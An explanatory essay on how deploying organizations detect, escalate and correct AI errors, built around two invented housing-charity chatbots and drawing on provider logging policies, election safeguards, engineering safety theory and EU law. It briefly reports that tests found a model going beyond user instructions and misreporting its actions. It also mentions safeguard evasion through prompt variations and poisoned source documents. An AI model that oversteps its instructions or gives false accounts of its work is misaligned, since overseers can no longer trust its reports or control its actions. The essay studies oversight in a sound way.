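# Deployer capacity and the safety of AI systems

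## What a deployer has to be able to do

Deployer capacity is an organization's ability to notice an AI model's mistakes and deal with them in time. Two organizations can use the same model for the same task and get different results because one is better at this. Tests of the model alone do not measure this ability.

Suppose two housing charities each run a website chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices, built on the same model. Both chatbots occasionally give a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. At the first charity, a caseworker reads a sample of the previous day's conversations every morning. She spots the wrong date and calls the head of advice, who stops the chatbot from answering eviction questions and has someone phone the tenant that afternoon. At the second charity, nobody reads the conversations, and the staff learn of the mistake weeks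 later from a tenant who has already missed the court date.

The model here is the trained program that turns a question into an answer. The system is everything the tenant deals with: the model, the charity's instructions for it, the documents it can look up, the filters around it and the web page it appears on. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services, as the charities do here.

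Even if we accept that the two charities will get different results, we still have to decide who is responsible for the difference. One view is that the provider should make the model safe enough for the second charity too, mainly through safeguards, which are technical measures in or around the model that prevent or block harmful outputs. Another is that the charity is responsible. A third is that the provider should decide who gets the model at all. Providers already do some of this. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved partners. This kind of condition on who may use a model, or for what, is an access gate. It would be a capacity gate if it depended on whether the charity could handle failures, and not only on who the charity is or what it intends.

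### Monitoring, escalation and response

Monitoring means noticing that the system has produced, or is about to produce, a harmful result. It requires records and people who read them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organization detect an incident and understand its causes. To understand the causes, the charity would need transcripts and a record of which version of the model was running at the time of the incident, what instructions it had and who approved the last change. The people reading these records also have to know the subject, because a volunteer who doesn't know housing law can read a wrong deadline without noticing the error.

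Software can do part of the reading, but someone still has to judge each alert, and there can be many. Software also misses things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure leaves out incidents nobody reported. Cloud companies have far more monitoring software than most charities do, so a small organization probably relies even more on people to report problems. A complaints line that tenants know about is therefore part of monitoring.

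Escalation means getting a noticed problem to someone with the authority to act on it. In practice, this requires a named person, a phone number and a deputy for when that person is away. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer exists on paper but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They want one named person to answer for the safety of the deployed system from end to end, and they want organizations to track how often reviewers escalate or overrule the system. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is. They also point out that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be working with a very good model or may have stopped reading, and the approval rate alone doesn't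 show which. A deployer could find out by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Sometimes the warning comes from outside the organization. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out AI models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who does not answer. A small charity may miss these emails because the address belongs to a volunteer who has left.

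Response means correcting, stopping or repairing the harm, including by switching the system off if necessary. Someone in the organization needs the password to do that. The organization also needs another way to serve people while the system is down, because a charity that replaced its phone line with a chatbot will hesitate to turn the chatbot off. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend deciding in advance what rate or kind of failure triggers a rollback, so that the person in charge doesn't have to argue about it during an incident. Repair also depends on reaching the people affected, which the charity can't do if its chatbot keeps tenants anonymous to protect their privacy.

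### A simple model of the difference

A short formula puts the pieces together:

expected harm = N × p × s × (1 − d × e × r)

N is the number of uses, p is the rate of dangerous outputs, and s is the severity of the harm each such output can do. The variables d, e and r are the chances that someone detects a problem, escalates it and responds in time. The number of dangerous outputs is N × p. The organization completes all three steps with probability d × e × r and fails at one or more of them with probability 1 − (d × e × r).

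In this example, each charity has 10,000 conversations a month and p is 0.1%, so each has ten dangerous outputs a month. We assume every harm is equally severe, with s = 1. These numbers and the ones below are fictitious, unlike evidence from real organizations, such as a study of clinics in Kenya.

If the first charity succeeds at each step 90% of the time, then d × e × r = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so even a careful organization fails to stop more than a quarter of the harm, or about 2.7 of the ten dangerous outputs. If the second charity notices 30% of problems, escalates half of those and responds in time to half of what it escalates, then d × e × r = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, and about 9.3 of the ten do harm.

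To match the first charity without changing anything about itself, the second would need a better model. The model's p would have to satisfy p × 0.925 = 0.1% × 0.271, which gives about 0.03%, so the provider would have to remove roughly 70% of the dangerous outputs.

Because the three chances multiply, improving one step does little if the others stay weak. Suppose the second charity buys monitoring software that raises only d, from 0.3 to 0.9. The product rises to 0.225, and on average 7.75 of the ten dangerous outputs still do harm. If the charity instead left monitoring as it is and made the later steps perfect, it could prevent at most three harms in ten, because nobody would notice the other seven problems.

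The formula is crude. Multiplying is exact only if e is the chance of escalation once someone has noticed a problem, and r is the chance of a timely response once someone has escalated it. Multiplying three averages that an organization measured separately can give the wrong answer, because the steps are not independent. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts almost at once. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a flood and a loss of cooling. In a charity the common cause is likely to be a person. If one coordinator reads the logs, makes the decisions and holds the password, never misses anything when she is there, and is at work nine days in ten, then each step works 90% of the time. All three together also work 90% of the time, not the 73% that multiplication gives. But nothing is caught while she is away, so a fault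 that starts when she leaves for a two-week holiday runs for two weeks. Overload makes things worse than the formula predicts, because after a bad update the alerts pile up on the same few people, and d, e and r fall just when p has risen.

Whether a deployer can correct an error also depends on timing. It has days to correct a wrong court deadline, but no time to correct a wrong dose that a caller takes within the minute, or a payment that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering) sends to an account that is emptied at once. When harm is instant or irreversible, r is close to zero after delivery, and only checks made before delivery help, such as a filter or a person who approves each payment. Kasneci and Kasneci propose grading these checks by risk: low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones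 need independent verification.

A safer model also shrinks the absolute gap between the charities. The second charity has about 6.5 more harmful outcomes a month than the first at p = 0.1%, and about 0.65 more at p = 0.01%. Although the ratio stays at about 3.4 to one, closing such a small gap may not justify much spending or regulation. However, organizations tend to use a model more as they come to trust it, and ten times as many conversations would cancel out a tenfold fall in p.

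Finally, both the provider and the deployer affect p. The charity picks the task, writes the instructions and supplies the documents. A deployer that restricts its chatbot to opening hours and office addresses lowers both p and s before any monitoring starts.

### Why a provider's test need not carry over

Deployer capacity is a hidden variable in most tests of AI models, meaning a factor that affects the result but is not recorded. A typical safety test puts a set of prompts to a model and counts the bad answers. That gives an estimate of p, and of s if the testers grade the answers by severity. The test involves no charity, so d, e and r are missing. A trial in a working organization does include them, but only at that organization's values. A trial at the first charity would find 2.7 harmful outcomes in 10,000 conversations. The second charity could read the results, adopt the same model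 for the same task and get 9.3.

Kasneci and Kasneci call it "evaluation deception" when people take a result that holds in a narrow test setting as evidence of safety in general. A deployer can make this mistake even when the test is accurate and no one has lied.

Older branches of engineering handle the problem by assessing a product only in the context of its use. McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call this downstream safety and contrast it with the upstream safety work of AI providers, which looks mostly at a model's capabilities. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would limit its force and take great care that its software is reliable. A factory robot mostly endangers the workers who service it, and their best protection may be a way to switch off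 its autonomy before they begin. A safety case sums up such an assessment in a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Car makers have a procedure for analyzing a part without knowing the vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found it difficult in practice. A flat electric motor might drive each wheel separately or only the rear axle, and the analyst has to work through every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so some writers conclude that safety is not a property of a model. The hidden variable alone does not support that conclusion. If a user asks for help with building a weapon, the harm depends mainly on whether the model helps, and a provider's test of whether it does carries over reasonably well from one deployer to the next. Provider tests carry over badly when the harm comes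 from an ordinary mistake that a competent organization would have caught.

### Who can see what

An organization can monitor only what it can see, which depends on how it gets the model. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single party can see every sign of harm. The terms below were in force in late 2026 and have been changing quickly.

When staff use a provider's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, the provider holds the conversations and the employer may not see any of them. OpenAI offers conversation logs only to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the versions for large organizations and for education, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. A workspace owner has to grant permission to read messages. The logs expire after 30 days, so a university can later check what a chatbot told a student only if it downloaded them in time. A charity whose staff use personal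 accounts has no such logs to download.

With a developer interface, the deployer's own software sends each question to the provider's model and gets the answer back. The imaginary charities would probably work this way. The deployer can record everything, including who asked and what happened afterwards, if someone builds a way to do it. The provider gets the text with little of that context. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and runs automated checks on them. A small group of approved reviewers can read what those checks flag, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

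The provider monitors for misuse, not on the deployer's behalf. Anthropic says it keeps data to catch users who send hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards, and to catch espionage or extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests. A wrong eviction deadline doesn't break any usage policy, so a system that looks for misuse is unlikely to flag it. For ordinary mistakes, then, d depends almost entirely on the deployer, even when the provider keeps the whole conversation.

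Many organizations rent models from a cloud reseller, which then does some of the monitoring that the provider would otherwise do. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Foundry service, Microsoft does not make their prompts and outputs available to OpenAI, but authorized Microsoft employees may review flagged material. Customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on AWS's Bedrock must agree that AWS may keep their inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and have its own people review them. AWS's *Data retention* rules out sharing that content with Anthropic, though as recently as June 2026 an earlier version required customers to share it.

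Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the outside models it classes as "Advanced AI" for up to 30 days, and requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic writes that data retained through Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. The two statements may be compatible, but a charity that has promised its tenants confidentiality would have to ask whether its data leaves Google's cloud. Whatever Google Cloud itself reviews, it makes customers responsible for monitoring their applications for security incidents and reporting them as necessary.

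Hospitals, banks and others with confidential data often want the provider to keep none of it. OpenAI offers this to approved customers as Zero Data Retention, and those customers become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models, and its staff may then read flagged content when this is needed to investigate or prevent severe risks.

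Some dangers become visible to providers only over many exchanges, for instance when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across related exchanges but show OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. Anthropic plans to roll out a similar program, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases starting in fall 2026. It would let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that the customer's own staff would review the data. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for their internal business applications, while its real-time filters still check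 all traffic.

These schemes protect privacy by having the deployer investigate misuse instead of the provider. They work only if the deployer has someone to read the provider's alerts and investigate them. Microsoft, which offers a similar arrangement, warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review and that customers should be ready to respond when it notifies them.

An **open-weight model** is one whose files anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. If the deployer runs it on its own machines, the provider sees no conversations and has no account to suspend. The deployer can record as much as it likes for as long as it likes, and it can switch the model off without asking anyone. It also has to do all the monitoring itself or pay someone else to. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company does not necessarily mean that anyone else monitors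 its use. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention rules that apply to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock. If the model's provider later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies already running and may not know whom to warn.

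## The view that a model should be safe in anyone's hands

The simplest way to protect the second charity's tenants would be to give the charity a better chatbot. If the model almost never got a deadline wrong, it would matter much less that nobody reads the transcripts. People who hold this view want providers to build and test their models assuming that some deployers will do no monitoring.

### Why the provider is well placed

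A provider can fix a problem once for everyone. Suppose 1,000 charities run chatbots on the same model. Better monitoring would require 1,000 managers to find staff, train them and keep them reading conversations, and the charities that most need this are the least likely to manage it. If the provider retrains the model, the error rate can fall at all 1,000, including those that never knew they had a problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that safety engineers in other industries similarly prioritize designing out hazards over responding to accidents.

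Some harms are also beyond a deployer's control, even if the deployer is a hospital with an incident plan. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries became safer gradually by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because a biological weapon made with AI's help, or an autonomous system that people can no longer control, could do irreversible or global harm.

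A deployer's monitoring may depend on the model's honesty. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS' *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). If an office used such a model to process refunds and checked the work by reading its summaries, a false summary would get past even a conscientious reviewer. The office could compare the summaries with its bank records, but a small organization may not realize that it needs to.

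Providers can run safety tests that a deployer such as a town hall can't. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models could plan and run an online influence campaign without human help. With safeguards in place, the company's latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested the models without safeguards to measure their capabilities, and two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. A deployer has no version without safeguards to test, so it couldn't learn how much the model's safety depends on them.

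Providers can also spot patterns across customers, such as an influence campaign spread over dozens of accounts. Anthropic has a team that investigates such coordinated abuse. OpenAI has similar teams and has published their findings regularly since February 2024, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

### Choosing where to intervene

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, defends a moderate version of the view in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He was responding to *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. O'Keefe thinks several of their points are important and some are incorrect. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it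 or the setting where people use it. He thinks choosing the best place takes skill and careful thought, so he rejects blanket statements that rule any of them out.

In this modest sense, "model property" means that changing the model is sometimes the best available way to reduce a risk. A person can accept that without believing that any model is safe in every setting.

The case for changing the model is strongest when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and the provider can block the dangerous ability without removing much else. Help with designing a new toxin fits these conditions well, because few people have a good reason to ask for it and a deployer can't take the answer back once someone has it.

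This view fits the case of eviction deadlines badly. A provider could train its model to refuse all questions about housing law, which would protect the second charity's tenants from wrong dates. But the first charity, which catches most of its chatbot's mistakes, would lose a useful service, and so would tenants who have no lawyer to ask. Changing the system would be better, for example by having the chatbot look up deadlines in a table that a housing lawyer keeps current, but the provider can't do that for every charity and jurisdiction.

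A restriction strict enough for the weakest deployer also limits what the strongest can do. Critics of model-centered regulation say that it can hold back useful applications while preventing little harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls many of these criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the dispute. It argues that people who manage AI risk have no shared framework for comparing interventions in data, models, applications and policies. Without one, two careful people could follow O'Keefe's advice and still disagree about where to intervene.

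### What providers do after release

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep correcting it after release. O'Brien and colleagues set out an early plan for this in 2023, concerned mainly with catastrophic risks. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, the provider could block particular users, or everyone except approved users. It could limit the number of requests per hour, filter certain outputs, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data). It could also forbid high-stakes uses or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

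Most of the plan is preparation. The company should decide in advance what triggers each restriction and who has the authority to impose it, and its contracts should tell customers that it may do so. It then watches for trouble, imposes restrictions when needed, and afterwards repairs the model and reviews what went wrong. In one invented example, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes AI agents practical for the first time, and a political group uses them to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list prepared in advance, such as emergency services. To do this, it must already know which customers provide services that people's lives depend on.

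By 2026 providers were doing much of this routinely. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring. Quick filters screen questions and answers as they pass, and slower, more thorough software examines whatever the filters flag. Other programs periodically search the logs for failures that the real-time checks missed. When OpenAI finds abuse, it may restrict or end the customer's access.

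Withdrawing a model is a much blunter measure. O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. The researchers expected withdrawal to become harder as customers built more on each model, and they warned that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users because of US export controls, not a fault in the models. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, effective immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the suspension to June 12 and the return to July 1. The suspension showed that a provider can stop a model everywhere at once. Every organization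 that relied on the two models had to find a substitute, which is easier with a fallback plan, so even a decision made entirely by the provider can do more damage at a weak deployer than at a strong one.

A provider can also hold a model back before anyone depends on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding models back protects weak deployers from new dangers, but not from the mistakes of models they already use.

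O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

The law has also concentrated on extreme events. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and injury that follows the theft of a model, so a chatbot error that made a thousand tenants miss their court dates would probably not qualify.

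### A test with voting questions

Voting is a good test of this view because providers have worked hard on it and a wrong answer can do real damage. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that voting questions are hard because registration deadlines, ballot rules and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. A voter who gets information from the last election can miss a deadline or go to the wrong place.

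Early results were poor. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others put common voting questions to five models. They rated about half of the answers inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians can vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. Nevada lets people register on election day, but four of the five models gave deadlines weeks earlier, Fortune (2024) reported.

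The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer interfaces they had used don't always give the same answers as the companies' own chatbots. Meta pointed out that it had a responsible-use guide for developers who build on its model, in effect passing responsibility to the deployer.

By the 2026 midterms, providers had added safeguards for voting questions, but some of these were features of their own apps. When someone asks Claude.ai about registration or polling places, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Anthropic describes both the banner and its standing instructions on political neutrality as features of Claude.ai, so a charity that builds its own chatbot through the developer interface would have to add something similar itself. As Tech Policy Press observes, the banner appears in addition to the generated answer. It therefore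 doesn't correct a wrong date in that answer, and the neutrality instructions don't supply poll closing times. Web search could make the answers more accurate, but only where someone has turned it on.

Someone who reaches Claude through a charity's website may get the same model with fewer protections than someone who uses Claude.ai, and a charity that never reads its transcripts is unlikely to notice. This is a problem for the claim that a safeguard built once protects everyone.

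In April 2026, Anthropic also published results from a test that gave its models 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The models were supposed to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did so every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. However, the test measured whether the models followed Anthropic's rules on misuse, not whether their facts were right. A model can decline every request for election misinformation and still give a voter the wrong deadline. In another test, on questions about the midterms, the two models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, but those figures don't show whether the answers were correct.

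OpenAI instead built voting data into ChatGPT's answers. The data comes from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, which compiles registration rules and polling places with state and local officials and tracks changes. OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026, that the feature was live in the United States. It presents the feature as part of ChatGPT, so a town hall that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model might not get the same data.

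Who benefits from a safeguard depends largely on where the provider puts it. Training changes the model itself, so every deployer of that version gets the result. A filter on the provider's servers covers the customers whose traffic passes through it, and a banner or data feed in the provider's app covers the people who use that app.

### When prevention fails

Providers' policies for their most capable models focus on preventing harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would coordinate if prevention failed. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably miss some failures. When that happens, the people in charge may have to work out for the first time who should call whom and what the others will do.

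Mengesha attributes this to incentives. Everyone benefits when society copes well with a failure, but the burden falls on whichever organization slows down or pays for standby staff, so each does too little. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they needed to contribute, even though they wanted to cooperate.

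In public health, the International Health Regulations oblige countries to report warning signs of disease within a fixed time, and nuclear operators share a standard scale for describing accidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. An organization might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. Mengesha admits that some organizations might file detailed plans that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

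Defenders of prevention can cite Mengesha's own concessions that prevention will mostly hold and that spending on it still comes first where human survival is at stake. A registry cannot recall a pathogen, and it would do little for the second charity, which has nobody to write a plan or carry one out. A safeguard in the model may be the only protection an organization like that gets.

That answer is convincing for irreversible harms if the prevention is good. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many of the companies wrote only that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development.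 The scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promises, but a deployer that relies entirely on its provider has little other evidence to judge it by.

The answer is weaker for ordinary mistakes. The frameworks mostly cover a few set categories of catastrophe, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so even a framework that works well would not address a mistake like a wrong court date.

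### If errors become rare

Error rates may keep falling until a deployer's capacity matters little. According to CyberScoop, AI systems have become better at basic facts about elections, but researchers and other experts still consider them far too unreliable to be a voter's main source of accurate or complete information.

If the dangerous-output rate p is close to zero, the expected harm, N × p × s × (1 − d × e × r), is also close to zero for any deployer, unless the number of uses N or the severity s grows enough to offset it. The view that models should be safe in anyone's hands would then be right about that kind of mistake, and making every charity employ someone to look for it would waste money.

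A model with a low average error rate can still have a high one in a particular place. It may answer questions about a large state correctly but make many mistakes about a small county whose website is out of date. Incomplete answers can also do harm, for example when the model tells a voter the correct deadline but not that the form needs a witness.

It is also harder to keep checking for errors when they are rare. If a caseworker reads 50 conversations a day and one in 1,000 contains a wrong deadline, she will find one about every 20 days. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, she will find one about every 200 days, and the charity may well have reassigned her by then. If the legislature shortens the deadline the following month and the chatbot keeps giving the old one, nobody will be reading the conversations. Improving the model may not prevent this, because the old deadline may come from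 a leaflet the charity uploaded.

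## The view that safety depends on the deploying organization, which should carry the duty

An AI provider cannot know that a charity's leaflet is out of date, but someone at the charity could find out in a few minutes. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that safety depends mainly on how and where an organization uses a model. If they are right, it makes sense to give that organization legal duties, as the European Union and the US federal government have begun to do.

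### What the model can't see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails, which trick people into opening dangerous links or attachments, to show that a model often lacks the facts it would need to prevent harm. Suppose someone asks for an email telling a colleague that a project deadline is close and that he needs to open the attached file. A project manager or a criminal might send that email. Whether it is harmful depends on the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to.

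If a criminal asks only for the text of an email, the model can't tell that request from an ordinary one and has to treat everyone who makes it alike. Suppose 1,000 people ask for such an email and five of them are criminals. The model can either help all five or refuse everyone, including the 995 people with ordinary work to do. A more intelligent model couldn't do better, because the requests are identical.

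Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. The same reasoning applies to disinformation, because even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarize true news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

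Their example of biological weapons is less convincing now. In 2024 they wrote that the information was readily available online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Since most of the questions an attacker would ask concern general biology, a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reported that by July 2026 leading models had surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols, and that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A model still can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, but helping an attacker has become more dangerous, so it can be worth refusing more researchers in order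 to stop attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a trade-off of this kind for sexual images. A model lacks information about whether the person pictured consented, so many developers have their models refuse to generate any nudity. They consider this worthwhile because people lose much less when models refuse to generate nudity than they would if models refused to write emails.

The argument shows that work on the model is not sufficient when harmful and harmless requests look the same. It does not show that such work is useless, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They also name a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The argument is therefore compatible with O'Keefe's reply that the model is sometimes the best place to intervene.

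The argument applies a little less to AI agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page it links to and sends the messages has information about the whole scheme, although a careful criminal could split the work among several accounts. Providers can also judge an account by its history. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than judging one request at a time, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and an investigator may already know of an attack that used the output.

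Concluding that deployers should be responsible requires a further step. The email scanner that stops a phishing attack usually belongs to the victim's email service, which is neither the model's provider nor its deployer. Narayanan and Kapoor do propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Depending on the harm, that could be the provider, a cloud company or the deployer.

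Their essay is also mostly about misuse. It sets aside the problem of people relying on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where it says studying models makes sense. A wrong eviction deadline is that kind of problem. The essay does not examine whether a small deployer has the staff or money to do better than the model's provider.

### Safety in a whole system

Safety engineers have long made a similar argument about accidents, and it fits the two housing charities better. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, holds that safety is an emergent property of a whole system and never of a single component (Singhal 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). An emergent property comes from the way the parts work together, so engineers have to control it at the level of the system.

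In the example of the outdated leaflet, the model repeats the leaflet accurately and the web page displays the answer properly. A volunteer compares some answers with the leaflet, as her manager told her to, and they match. The tenant still gets the old deadline, although each part worked as intended. The charity can't control this error because news of the change in the law never reaches the person who updates the leaflet, and testing the model wouldn't reveal that gap.

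McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers look for such problems. The engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Then they work backward through the human and technical failures that could cause it, down to a sticking valve. They try to design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard. They also ask whether the system could do harm while working as its designers intended, a question that became more important when machines began to act autonomously.

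The hazard at the charity is that a tenant relies on a wrong deadline. The cause might be the model, the leaflet, a question that leaves out the type of tenancy, or a reader who doesn't know the law. The charity could reduce this risk without a better model by putting a review date on every leaflet, having the chatbot ask about the tenancy before answering, and giving tenants a phone number to confirm the deadline.

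The same approach makes it hard to judge a provider's test results in isolation. In conventional engineering, the target may be at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. In tests of AI models, attackers have got past the safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues write that this looks very far from acceptable, but that the answer depends on the use. For example, a chatbot limited to office addresses can do little damage.

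Some safety researchers study why things usually go right. Their approach, called Safety-II, attributes safety largely to people's ability to adapt when something unexpected happens. On this account, deployer capacity produces much of the safety in ordinary work.

In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency reach a compatible conclusion about power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They treat an organization's capacity to respond as one of five dimensions of AI risk, and argue that when it is weak, risks in the other four get worse. Their example is a grid operator with an AI assistant that reads manuals and maintenance records. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired staff member accepts it because it looks like normal procedure, and the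 repair takes longer because nobody has settled how responsibilities are divided between the vendor and the grid operator. They judge that the most effective defenses rarely involve the model alone. The paper synthesizes existing literature and its scenario is invented, so it doesn't measure how much better a well-run grid operator would do.

The engineering tradition supports judging safety in context but doesn't leave that judgment to the user. McDermid and colleagues write that in industries such as aerospace, developers do much of the analysis and independent experts scrutinize it. The analysts also need to see the design. A charity that rents a model can't look inside it, and even the provider can't fully explain how it works.

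The provider and the deployer each need knowledge that the other has. A provider may know that its model does worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. A company that wants to use the model in self-driving cars has to find out whether French road signs differ from German ones in a way that matters, and whether British roads differ more. McDermid and colleagues suggest a joint safety case, with one part covering the general model and its safeguards and another covering the system, its hazards and the people overseeing it. A red team, meaning people who look for weaknesses, would present the opposing case. The proposal still needs research, and the authors think that engineers can't do this analysis by hand, as they mostly do now, at the scale of general-purpose AI.

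### How rarely anyone audits organizations

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in May 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that when an AI company discovers worrying behavior in its system, the risk depends largely on the company's processes for identifying and responding to it. The company might escalate the problem quickly, or play it down to focus on something else. They add that most safety failures stem partly from how organizations manage risk, not only from flaws in a system's design.

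An audit of an organization would check whether a critical system keeps working when an employee makes a mistake, an insider causes trouble or a component fails. Bengio and colleagues say that such audits are uncommon in AI and that some organizations using AI lack effective safety measures. They give no figures for either claim, and their main example is an AI company rather than a charity or a town hall. Still, many of the contributors work at leading AI companies and government safety institutes, so they would probably know if such audits were common.

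According to the *Consensus*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Its research priorities include finding out why organizations fail to apply safeguards they already have, and it calls for stronger incentives and accountability for AI developers. A companion report on AI agents divides the work of managing risk among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, because none of them can ensure safety alone.

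### What European law requires of deployers

The most detailed duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even if the two charities were in Europe, their chatbots would probably not count as high-risk, because the chatbots give information and don't make decisions about tenants.

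Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers each part of deployer capacity:

- **Monitoring.** The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only to the extent that it controls them.
- **Human oversight.** It must assign people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.
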